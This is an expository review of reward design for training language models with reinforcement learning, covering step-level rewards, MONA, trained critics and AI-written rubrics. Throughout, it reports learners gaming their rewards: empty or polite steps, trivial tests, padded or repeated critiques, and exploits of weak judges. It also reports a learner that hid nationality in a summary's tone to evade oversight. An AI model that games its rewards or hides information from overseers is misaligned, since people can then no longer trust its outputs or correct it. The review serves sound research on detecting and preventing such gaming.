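Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward plus all the later ones. Cheng and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a solution from one of their training runs. The solution had three steps of thinking followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The thinking steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps received negative credit, even one that the scorer had rated at 0.90. An update like this teaches the learner to think about the problem without solving it.

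Their method, PURE, bases the credit on the worst step instead:

credit = the worst step's score, for that step and every step before it

credit = 0, for every step after it

In practice, PURE uses a smoothed version of this rule. In the example, it gave all nine steps small negative credits, with the largest penalty on the first mistake.

With summed credit, training of a 7B Qwen mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. Basing credit on the worst solution step gave much better results, shown here for three models.

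| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Outcome checks only | 40.6 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Worst-step credit only | 40.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Worst-step credit, plus outcome checks on 10% of problems | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

On one benchmark, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with outcome checks in about 30% as many updates. Combining the two rewards worked best for all three learners, but one learner's average of 53.3 with the combination depends heavily on a single benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 with the combination and 60 with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, that learner averaged between 45.3 and 46.0 under all three rewards.

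These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how the runs ended. Every learner trained on step scores alone eventually gamed them, so PURE delayed gaming but did not prevent it. In one run, gaming began at about training step 270, when the step reward kept rising but the share of correct answers fell sharply. The learners got high scores for writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a polite sentence can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

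### Outcome checks and retrained scorers

Checking answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep Cheng and colleagues' training stable at their normal settings. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores, a run collapsed at training step 365. A few steps earlier, the checker had started to accept long, repetitive answers that happened to end correctly, and the learner took only about five updates to learn to write them. Giving such answers no reward helped little, because the learner began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

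An outcome check can also gate the step scores, so that they count only if the final answer is right. A harmless opening then earns nothing on its own. But the learner also gets no credit for good steps in failed attempts, and giving that credit is one of the main reasons to reward progress under a prover. Adding the outcome to the step scores preserves the credit, but a learner that can't solve the problem can still earn reward by gaming the steps.

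Developers can also retrain the scorer as the learner changes, as Cui and colleagues did in PRIME. This can remove an exploit once the new training data includes examples of it labelled as wrong. Retraining therefore needs a source of labels, which in PRIME was an answer checker. Rahman and colleagues kept their scorer fixed and relied on format rules. On five shared benchmarks, their learner averaged 48.9%, close to the 49.5% for RL Tango, a method that trains the scorer and learner together. These results come from separate papers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

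### Far-sighted approval for single steps

Some gaming takes several steps, where an early step makes a later reward easier to earn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A judge model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its code passed these tests but did badly on a better set that the researchers had held back.

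MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It gives each step credit only for its own reward:

credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval predicts how useful the step will be later. With MONA, the learner gains nothing from writing easy tests, because the reward for the code no longer counts towards the test-writing step. Farquhar and colleagues ran both methods ten times each with the same rewards. The MONA learners received less measured reward, but their code did better on the held-back tests.

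The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another task, the learner summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. When they based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summary, the learner conveyed nationality through the summary's tone. Progress rewards may carry the same risk, because they also let another policy finish the task. The risk is probably smaller in mathematics, where an early step can't easily corrupt the answer check. More generally, penalizing a model for writing something in its reasoning can teach it to leave that out without changing what it does.

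MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA learner would be very unlikely to find such a move. In a small grid world, letting the learner plan further ahead tended to improve performance but also made gaming more likely. MONA also doesn't address gaming within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected output for each test. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

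### DeepSeek-R1 and later training runs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an open reasoning model that learned mainly from outcome rewards. Its developers also tried process rewards but dropped them for three reasons. First, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, they found it hard to judge whether a step was right, since automatic labels might not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, they thought the model would inevitably game a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer would take more computation and complicate training.

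The developers still found process reward models useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning they judged the benefit too small to justify the added computation. They give no figures for these experiments and caution that their failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. The later experiments support their concerns, since splitting and merging steps both exploit the lack of a fixed definition of a step.

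Agents that use software tools avoid some of these difficulties. Each tool call is a natural step, and the tool's response gives some evidence of whether the call worked. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a model judge each turn several times using that response, and adds the average judgement to the outcome reward. It reports that these step scores help in long tasks. But Farquhar and colleagues warn against relying on observed consequences, as this approach does, so it may be risky if the agent can influence the tool's response.

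*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a foundation model for scientific work, gives step feedback a more limited role. An outcome check determines whether the agent solved the task. If the agent succeeded, messages with clear errors, such as invalid or repeated tool calls, receive less credit or a penalty. If it failed, the step feedback has no effect, so the agent can't use it to offset the failure. *Orchard* (2026) has a judge model rate how carefully a coding agent tested its own work, because both robust and lucky fixes can pass the final tests.

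It is still unclear whether agents need step rewards. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a 9B Qwen model trained on software tasks with outcome rewards improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. With verifiable step rewards, it improved throughout the 30-step run. However, the outcome-reward run broke down so quickly that it may have had other problems. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards can be enough for long interactive tasks if developers fix the other causes of stalled training. *RLVP* (2026) takes a position in between. It warns that most learned step rewards are fragile once a learner optimizes them, and finds that even a dense potential helps only under certain conditions.

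## Critics trained on whether the revision improves

Written critiques can give the actor more information than step scores, but they are harder to grade. A developer can grade the critique itself, or let the actor revise its answer and grade the revision.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code, on human ratings of the critiques themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

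On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it made far more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one.

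To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of problems listed

With a larger bonus, CriticGPT finds more real bugs but also invents more. People who edited its critiques partly avoided this trade-off, since their reviews were about as thorough as the model's but contained fewer invented problems. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best policy, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of RLHF. They assumed that catching more bugs would help.

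### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Checking only the critic's verdict takes less computation. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5B model to critique each step of its own mathematical reasoning, and rewarded it when its verdict on the final answer was right. The model recognized 42.6% of its wrong answers, up from 21.2% without this reward. The researchers looked for signs that the model was gaming the reward and found none. But when they also used the step verdicts to reward the reasoning, accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 49.6%, and the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell slightly.

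When a critic has only two options, a correct choice is weak evidence of a good critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which critique two answers and then choose the better one. When the models' critiques were compared with human ones, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices turned out to have flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from one 7B reward model. Such mismatches were rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

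### Rewarding the revised program

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic by grading the revision that follows its feedback. The method, CTRL, uses one copy of a 32B Qwen coding model as the critic and a frozen copy as the actor. The actor writes a program, and the critic comments on it, suggests changes and gives a verdict. The actor then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new version passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

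On hard problems, few critiques lead to a correct program, so Xie and colleagues first trained the critic to imitate critiques that the same model had written with access to test results. They then switched to GRPO, which compared several critiques of the same program. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Correct after one revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs spoiled |
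|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained Qwen with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| After imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

CTRL fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o did, so its advantage came from breaking fewer correct ones. The critic trained only by imitation broke 38% of the correct programs, compared with 11% for CTRL. CTRL, which had no access to the tests, also matched the untrained critic that could read their results.

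After five rounds of critique and revision, CTRL raised the success rate to 16.24%. It also helped a stronger actor, GPT-4o, improve from 20.61% to 25.45% in five rounds, while GPT-4o's critiques of its own programs left the rate unchanged. But on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, one round with CTRL helped GPT-4o less than one round with the untrained Qwen critic. With Qwen as the actor, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts.

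### Critics that leave everything alone

*Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic on the correctness of revisions and found that the critic became too conservative, encouraging the actor to keep its answers. The paper concludes that this reward is not enough by itself. However, CTRL's critic prompted larger changes than the untrained critic did.

The difference may depend on how often the actor's first answer is right. Suppose one critic approves everything, and another fixes half of the wrong answers but spoils a quarter of the right ones. If the actor starts with 70% right, the first critic gets an average reward of 0.7 and the second gets 0.675. If the actor starts with 8% right, as on CodeContests, the first gets 0.08 and the second gets 0.52.

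*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages and also rewards it for telling right answers from wrong ones. *RefCritic* (2025) likewise combines rewards for accurate judgement and effective revision. *ReCrit* (2026) gives a large reward for correcting a wrong answer and a small one for preserving a right answer. It gives a large penalty for making a right answer wrong and a small one for leaving a wrong answer wrong, since a larger penalty for the latter could teach the model to revise blindly. The sizes of these rewards and penalties matter only when training compares critiques of different first answers. If a GRPO group contains critiques of just one answer, only two of the four cases can occur, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of these sizes.

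*ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in images and text, rewards its critic for feedback only if a frozen actor's revision verifiably improves. Other feedback counts as neutral, so the critic gains nothing from generic advice.

### Critique utility in general tasks

Most writing tasks have no tests to run, so a judge model has to compare the revision with the original. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called RCO. For each answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the actor writes five revisions for each critique. A 72B Qwen model compares every revision with the original twice, swapping their order to cancel any preference for the first or second position. A critique's utility is the average of its ten results, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

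Training then moves the critic towards

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × e^(utility / β)

With β = 0.5, for example, a critique with utility 0.9 gains 2.7 times as much probability as one with utility 0.4. This preserves how much better one critique is than another, whereas ordinary DPO would keep only their ranking.

The main baseline used DPO on the same judge's preferences between critiques. The table shows the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the originals across conversation, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code.

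| Critic model | Untrained | Trained on critique preferences | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

RCO's reward averaged ten verdicts for each critique, so it gave the critic more information than the baseline did, as well as a different kind. The test also measured almost exactly what RCO had trained for. However, Yu and colleagues found that revisions were more accurate on benchmarks of mathematics, code and factual questions too, so the critic had learned more than how to get favourable verdicts from a judge.

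When the actors revised their answers without a separate critic, GPT-4 preferred the revision 72.6% of the time. With the untrained Llama-2-7B critic, the rate was slightly lower. A revision can therefore improve an answer for reasons unrelated to the critique, but a reward based only on the revision still gives the critique credit.

### Better critiques that help no more

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated the critic's contribution from the actor's. In one set of comparisons, they replaced a small critic with a larger one from the same family and kept the first response and the actor fixed. In the other, they kept the critique fixed and replaced the actor that made the revision. Each comparison covered 1,000 prompts from the WritingBench benchmark. The table averages the results for Qwen and Llama models,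 on ten-point scales.

| Change | Judged quality of the critique | How closely the actor followed it | Improvement in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same actor | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger actor, same critique | unchanged | +1.29 | +0.39 |

A judge model rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but the same actor didn't follow them more closely and improved only slightly more. Larger actors gained more from the same critique. Part of that gain probably arose because larger models revise better even without a critique, but this doesn't explain why they followed the critique so much more closely.

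In one case, an 8B Qwen model was the actor, revising a martial-arts story. An 8B critic suggested specific additions, including a former rival, and the actor made most of them. A 32B critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, and the actor used only fragments of it. The 32B critic's advice scored higher for quality (9.00 versus 8.33) but much lower for how closely the actor followed it (3.50 versus 8.75). Kim and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical.

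### One critique under three rewards

Kim and colleagues propose a reward called TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). A judge model reads the prompt, the first response, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed the advice, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and the revision stay faithful to the prompt. The judge rates each of these from 1 to 10 and then gives an overall score on the same scale, which becomes the reward.

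Suppose a story has stiff dialogue and an abrupt ending. The critic writes, "The brothers' quarrel is never resolved. Rebuild the last three scenes so that the quarrel, the storm and the broken lamp come together." The actor can't do this, so it leaves the ending alone and improves the dialogue, which makes the story better overall.

A reward for critique quality doesn't depend on the revision, so this critique would score high for identifying an important problem and proposing a specific remedy, even though this actor couldn't use the advice. A reward for revision gain compares only the two stories, so the critic would get full marks for dialogue it never mentioned. TAISCORE should be low because the actor didn't follow the advice and the ending didn't improve.

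The joint score can also favor an easy, minor change over a more valuable one that the actor completes only in part. Suppose the critic had written, "Add a line in which the brothers shake hands." The actor would have added it, and the ending might have improved a little. That critique could score well because the weakness is real, the actor followed the advice and the targeted aspect improved. The judge is instructed to reserve high scores for important problems, but the reward has no other protection against this.

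### Training the critic and actor in turn

Kim and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as the critic and one as the actor. The critic writes four critiques of the same response, the actor revises the response under each, and GRPO trains the critic on the scores of the four revisions. The updated critic then helps the actor produce new revisions. A judge that can't see the critiques selects revisions that beat their originals, and DPO trains the actor to prefer them, so that it learns to write the better version at the first attempt. The full method repeats both training steps three times, because an improved actor makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice.

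The table compares sources of critiques on WritingBench, where the actor initially scored 72.33 out of 100. The middle column shows how much one revision added to the score before the actor was trained. The last column shows the trained actor's score on its first attempts.

| Source of critiques | Gain from one revision | Score after training the actor |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | – |
| Untrained 120B model | +1.49 | 75.41 |
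| 8B critic trained on critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| 8B critic trained on revision gain | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| 8B critic trained on TAISCORE | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| The same, alternating with the actor | – | 76.72 |

The middle column is the clearest evidence that the critiques themselves helped. When Kim and colleagues gave the actor a TAISCORE critique written for a different response, the actor gained 0.55 points, less than it did with no critique.

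The 8B critic outperformed gpt-oss-120B but had learned from that model's scores, which suggests that a large model can be more useful for judging critiques than for writing them. The untrained 120B critic still achieved about 70% of the total rise from 72.33 to 76.72, and alternating the training added 0.76 points. The comparison with the revision-gain reward is also imperfect. That reward has only three values, compared with TAISCORE's ten, so all four critiques in a group can easily tie and leave the critic with nothing to learn from.

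Three human annotators, who didn't know which system had written which response, saw larger differences. By majority vote on 50 prompts, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained actor on 35 and the actor trained with the 120B critic on 7. They preferred the alternating version to the single-stage one by 36 to 5.

To test whether a critic can help an actor it wasn't trained with, Kim and colleagues trained two more critics, one with Llama-3.2-3B as its actor and one with Qwen3-4B, and used them to help train the 8B actor. The scores were 74.62 and 75.08, compared with 75.96 for the critic trained with the 8B actor. Some of the critic's skill therefore transfers, but both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained 120B model. The experiment didn't test a critic trained with a stronger actor.

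### Learning from human critiques

Developers can also judge a critic against human critiques, rewarding it for making the same points as a person. Wang and colleagues did this with generative reward models, and at first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse even as its reward rose.

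Of the measures Wang and colleagues compared on 49 critiques, a version of recall was the most accurate. It identified good and bad critiques correctly 94% of the time, but none of those critiques came from a model trained to score well on it. They switched to F1, which combines recall (the share of the human's points that the model also makes) with precision (the share of the model's points that match the human's). If a person made three points, a list of 20 that includes all three has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.26.

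With longer training, the model found another exploit and began repeating identical criticisms. Its critiques became very long and earned more reward, but it became less accurate at choosing between answers. Repetition raises precision if the scorer counts each repeat of a matching point as another match. Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments, but they don't report how well this worked.

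They did test another guard, which gives no credit for the critique when the model chooses the wrong answer. For a 7B model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4% with this guard, 62.8% without it, and 61.6% when the model was rewarded only for its choice. The 63.4% is recalculated from the individual benchmark scores because the paper's stated average of 64.8% doesn't match them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that lists the key points a good critique should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or misstated, and the critique's score is

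2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated)

A critique that matches three of four key points scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates it. Repeating a point doesn't raise the score, because each point counts once. Irrelevant extra criticisms don't lower the score, so a model could still pad its critiques, but the trained models' critiques were about as long as those from other methods. A 4B model averaged 69.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for Wang and colleagues' method trained on the same data. In a 12B model, removing the reward for key points raised the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%.

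### Critics that hand over the answer

A critic can also raise its reward by putting the answer in the critique. If it writes a corrected program and the actor copies it, CTRL's reward is 1, the same as for a useful hint. A user who only wants a working program may not mind, but the reward then measures how well the critic solves problems instead of how well it explains mistakes, and an actor trained on such revisions is imitating the critic.

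Kim and colleagues instruct their critic not to rewrite the response. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for agents, limits each critique to one or two high-level suggestions. Critics may follow such instructions less closely during reinforcement learning unless the reward enforces them. TAISCORE's instructions to the judge don't mention rewriting, so an actor that copies a paragraph from the critique would count as following the advice perfectly.

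The same problem arises for teachers that have seen the solution. When a model chooses the wrong answer in every attempt, Li and colleagues show it which key points one of its critiques missed or misstated and ask it to try again. They withhold the correct choice because the model could otherwise switch to the other answer without improving its critique. The key points may still reveal the choice, since a point like "answer B gets the date wrong" favours answer A.

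### How far to trust the judge

CTRL relies on program tests, but RCO, TAISCORE and the comparisons with human critiques all depend on a judge model. To check their judge, gpt-oss-120B, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. The two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither had scored as ties. Their top-scoring critiques overlapped for 89.5% of prompts, although ties make overlap more likely. The critiques came from Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained to maximize the score, so agreement could be lower on critiques that exploit one judge's weaknesses.

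Judges seem to need a reference to assess critiques reliably. On Wang and colleagues' 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed critiques correctly 73% of the time by itself and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. McAleese and colleagues similarly found that people agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug. TAISCORE's judge has no such reference, although it is at least shown what the actor did with the advice.

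## Rubrics written and graded by AI

Judges find a critique easier to assess when they have a list of points to look for, and the same holds for answers in general. A rubric provides such a list. The judge model answers yes or no to each criterion, whose weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. In a common version, the reward is

reward = (weights of wanted criteria met + sizes of weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / sizes of all weights

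so it always lies between 0 and 1. People can write rubrics, but a large training set needs thousands of them, so developers often have a language model write them too.

Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed, and the learner gives three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose for at least ten minutes | 4 | yes | yes | no |
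| Says to lean forward | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Says when to get medical help | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Recommends tilting the head back | −2 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A judge that only decided whether each answer was complete and correct would fail all three, and GRPO would have no signal to learn from. With the rubric, the mean reward is 0.53 and the advantages are 0.27, 0.07 and −0.33 before division by the standard deviation. Training then favors the best answer over the worst, but it also makes the second answer slightly more likely, including its harmful advice, because the penalty for that advice is too small. Adding up the weights also discards information, since an answer that fails only on leaning forward and one that fails only on medical help both get 0.8.

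### When the judge gives undeserved credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

To study the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with AI-written rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and the other used gpt-oss-120B as a strong one. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the learner's answers but did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

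Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. Larger learners, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no safer, as the medical share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

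These percentages are an imperfect measure of gaming. When a learner stops improving, it earns few new credits honestly, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of new credits, and the percentage can rise even if gaming doesn't. The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been deserved.

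HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives firmer evidence. The score of the learner with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The learner with the strong judge scored 31.6% at the same point.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause, and found three kinds of error:

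- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. "Pinch your nose" would earn the credit for pinching it for at least ten minutes.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. "Try not to swallow the blood" would earn the credit for leaning forward.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something merely related, such as pinching the bridge of the nose instead of the soft part.

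The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share for both. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much credit for a criterion depends on the content it is meant to reward. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that satisfied that criterion, and the answers were graded again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit 93.1% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. Some edits may have left traces of the required content. Even so, a learner trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge would lose surprisingly little reward by leaving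 that content out.

### Which biases a learner finds first

In ordinary training, several biases of the judge act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

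The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. Gaming is evident when the learner gets the bonus more often while its ordinary score stalls or falls.

A 4B Qwen model gamed the bonus in six of eight runs, which covered each feature on both instruction-following and medical tasks. Gaming began sooner when the feature was already more strongly associated with good answers. In the medical runs, it began at step 68 for blessings, which were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and at step 460 for self-praise, which had only about half the odds of appearing in good answers as in bad ones. This fits how policy gradients work, because training on real quality also reinforces whatever accompanies it. But with gaming in only six runs, the pattern could have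 other causes.

The rewarded format spread more slowly than the other rewarded features once the learner had found it. When asked, the untrained model produced the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

The damage was sometimes large. During training with the self-praise bonus, the medical learner's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas it rose to 47.4 without a bonus. With each of the other two medical biases it exploited, its score still rose slightly.

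Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where gaming began by comparing early and late answers. It has access to the total reward but not the bonus. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read each step separately, missed three of the six cases.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Better judging can't repair an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical learner trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when grading without it.

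The graders without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

These graders were not entirely neutral, because they were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. With different instructions, they might have preferred the original model by a smaller margin, but that would not account for the loss of factual accuracy.

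The likely cause is that most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for facts to mention and one for making no false statements, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer that covers five of the facts earns 0.6. A long answer that covers all nine and adds several false claims earns 0.9. After the first false claim, further ones carry no penalty, so adding anything that could match a criterion can raise the learner's score but not lower it.

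The trained model's answers changed accordingly, with their average length rising from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for "mention" criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for "avoid" criteria. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more "mention" criteria but not more "avoid" criteria.

A comparison with HealthBench supports this explanation. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things a response should avoid. Excluding ties, the two kinds of grading conflicted in this direction on 33% of its prompts, compared with 70% for the AI-written rubrics. But the prompts also differed, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of penalties by training the same learner with and without extra ones.

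Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, found a similar gap in 12,147 cases where a model-written rubric favoured the worse of two answers. In a third of them, the favoured answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. Ambiguous wording explained 29%, and a wrong or outdated answer key 14%. A missing reward for good content explained at most 1%, so longer lists of things to mention would have helped very little.

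### Rubrics that follow the learner

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the learner improves, for the same reason that an easy problem does. If the learner meets a criterion with probability p, independently of the others, that criterion adds

(share of total weight)² × p(1 − p)

to the reward variance. A fixed rubric also can't penalize a habit that the learner develops later.

Some methods therefore write new criteria during training. DR Tulu, an open model that researches questions and writes reports, was trained this way. Its new criteria came from contrasts between answers to the same prompt, and were kept if their scores varied. Online rubric elicitation gets its criteria by comparing pairs of answers. RLAC replaces the full list of criteria with an adversarial critic, which picks the most likely fault in each answer. An outside check, such as running the code, determines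 whether the fault is real, and both the critic and the model that wrote the answer are trained on the result. The critic adapts to the learner, like the critics trained alongside an actor, but it earns no reward for inventing faults.

One weakness of selecting criteria by how much their scores vary is that, as Dai and colleagues point out, a criterion can separate answers without favouring the better one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the learner's answers differ most. Late in training, the learner scored 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard with POW3R and 28.2% with fixed weights, as graded by a stronger judge than the one used in training. The difference is small and comes from one run, but it fits the earlier finding that a learner can quickly pick up the flaws of a flawed reward with high variance.

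MetaRubric adapts the rubric to the learner's errors instead. At the end of each stage, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the learner fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, but keeps a new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel. Within a stage, a criterion earns

credit = smallest of (satisfaction, coverage, support)

so an answer must contain the required content and have evidence for it.

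If the main benefit came from closing loopholes, the final rubric should work well when used from the start of training. Fan and Yoon retrained a 4B Qwen model with it and measured accuracy on HealthBench-Hard.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| MetaRubric, final rubric throughout | 9.0 |
| MetaRubric, initial descriptions and weights throughout | 9.9 |
| MetaRubric, adapting the rubric | 13.0 |

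The final rubric was no better than the initial one, which suggests that the benefit came from changing the rubric as the learner changed. However, each result comes from a single run. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric scored 10.6, and a variant called Dr. GRPO scored 13.3 without adapting anything, so it is hard to know how much the adaptation helped.

Dai and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. In their system, a model writes its own medical tasks and rubrics, and a 9B learner trains on them. The learner scored 42.4 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, and 50.6 when the system also adapted the tasks and rubrics to the learner's mistakes.

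Adding an adversary then raised the score to 53.3. The adversary reads each new rubric and writes an answer that is as useless as possible but still scores well. A copy of the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.2, the system adds criteria that favour the honest answer and tries again, up to twice. These additions cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01.

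Adapting to the learner therefore contributed about three-quarters of the total gain, and the adversary contributed the rest. The split is rough because adapting changed the tasks as well as the rubrics and probably closed some loopholes too. It didn't close all of them, and after the first repair the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

### How much the guards help

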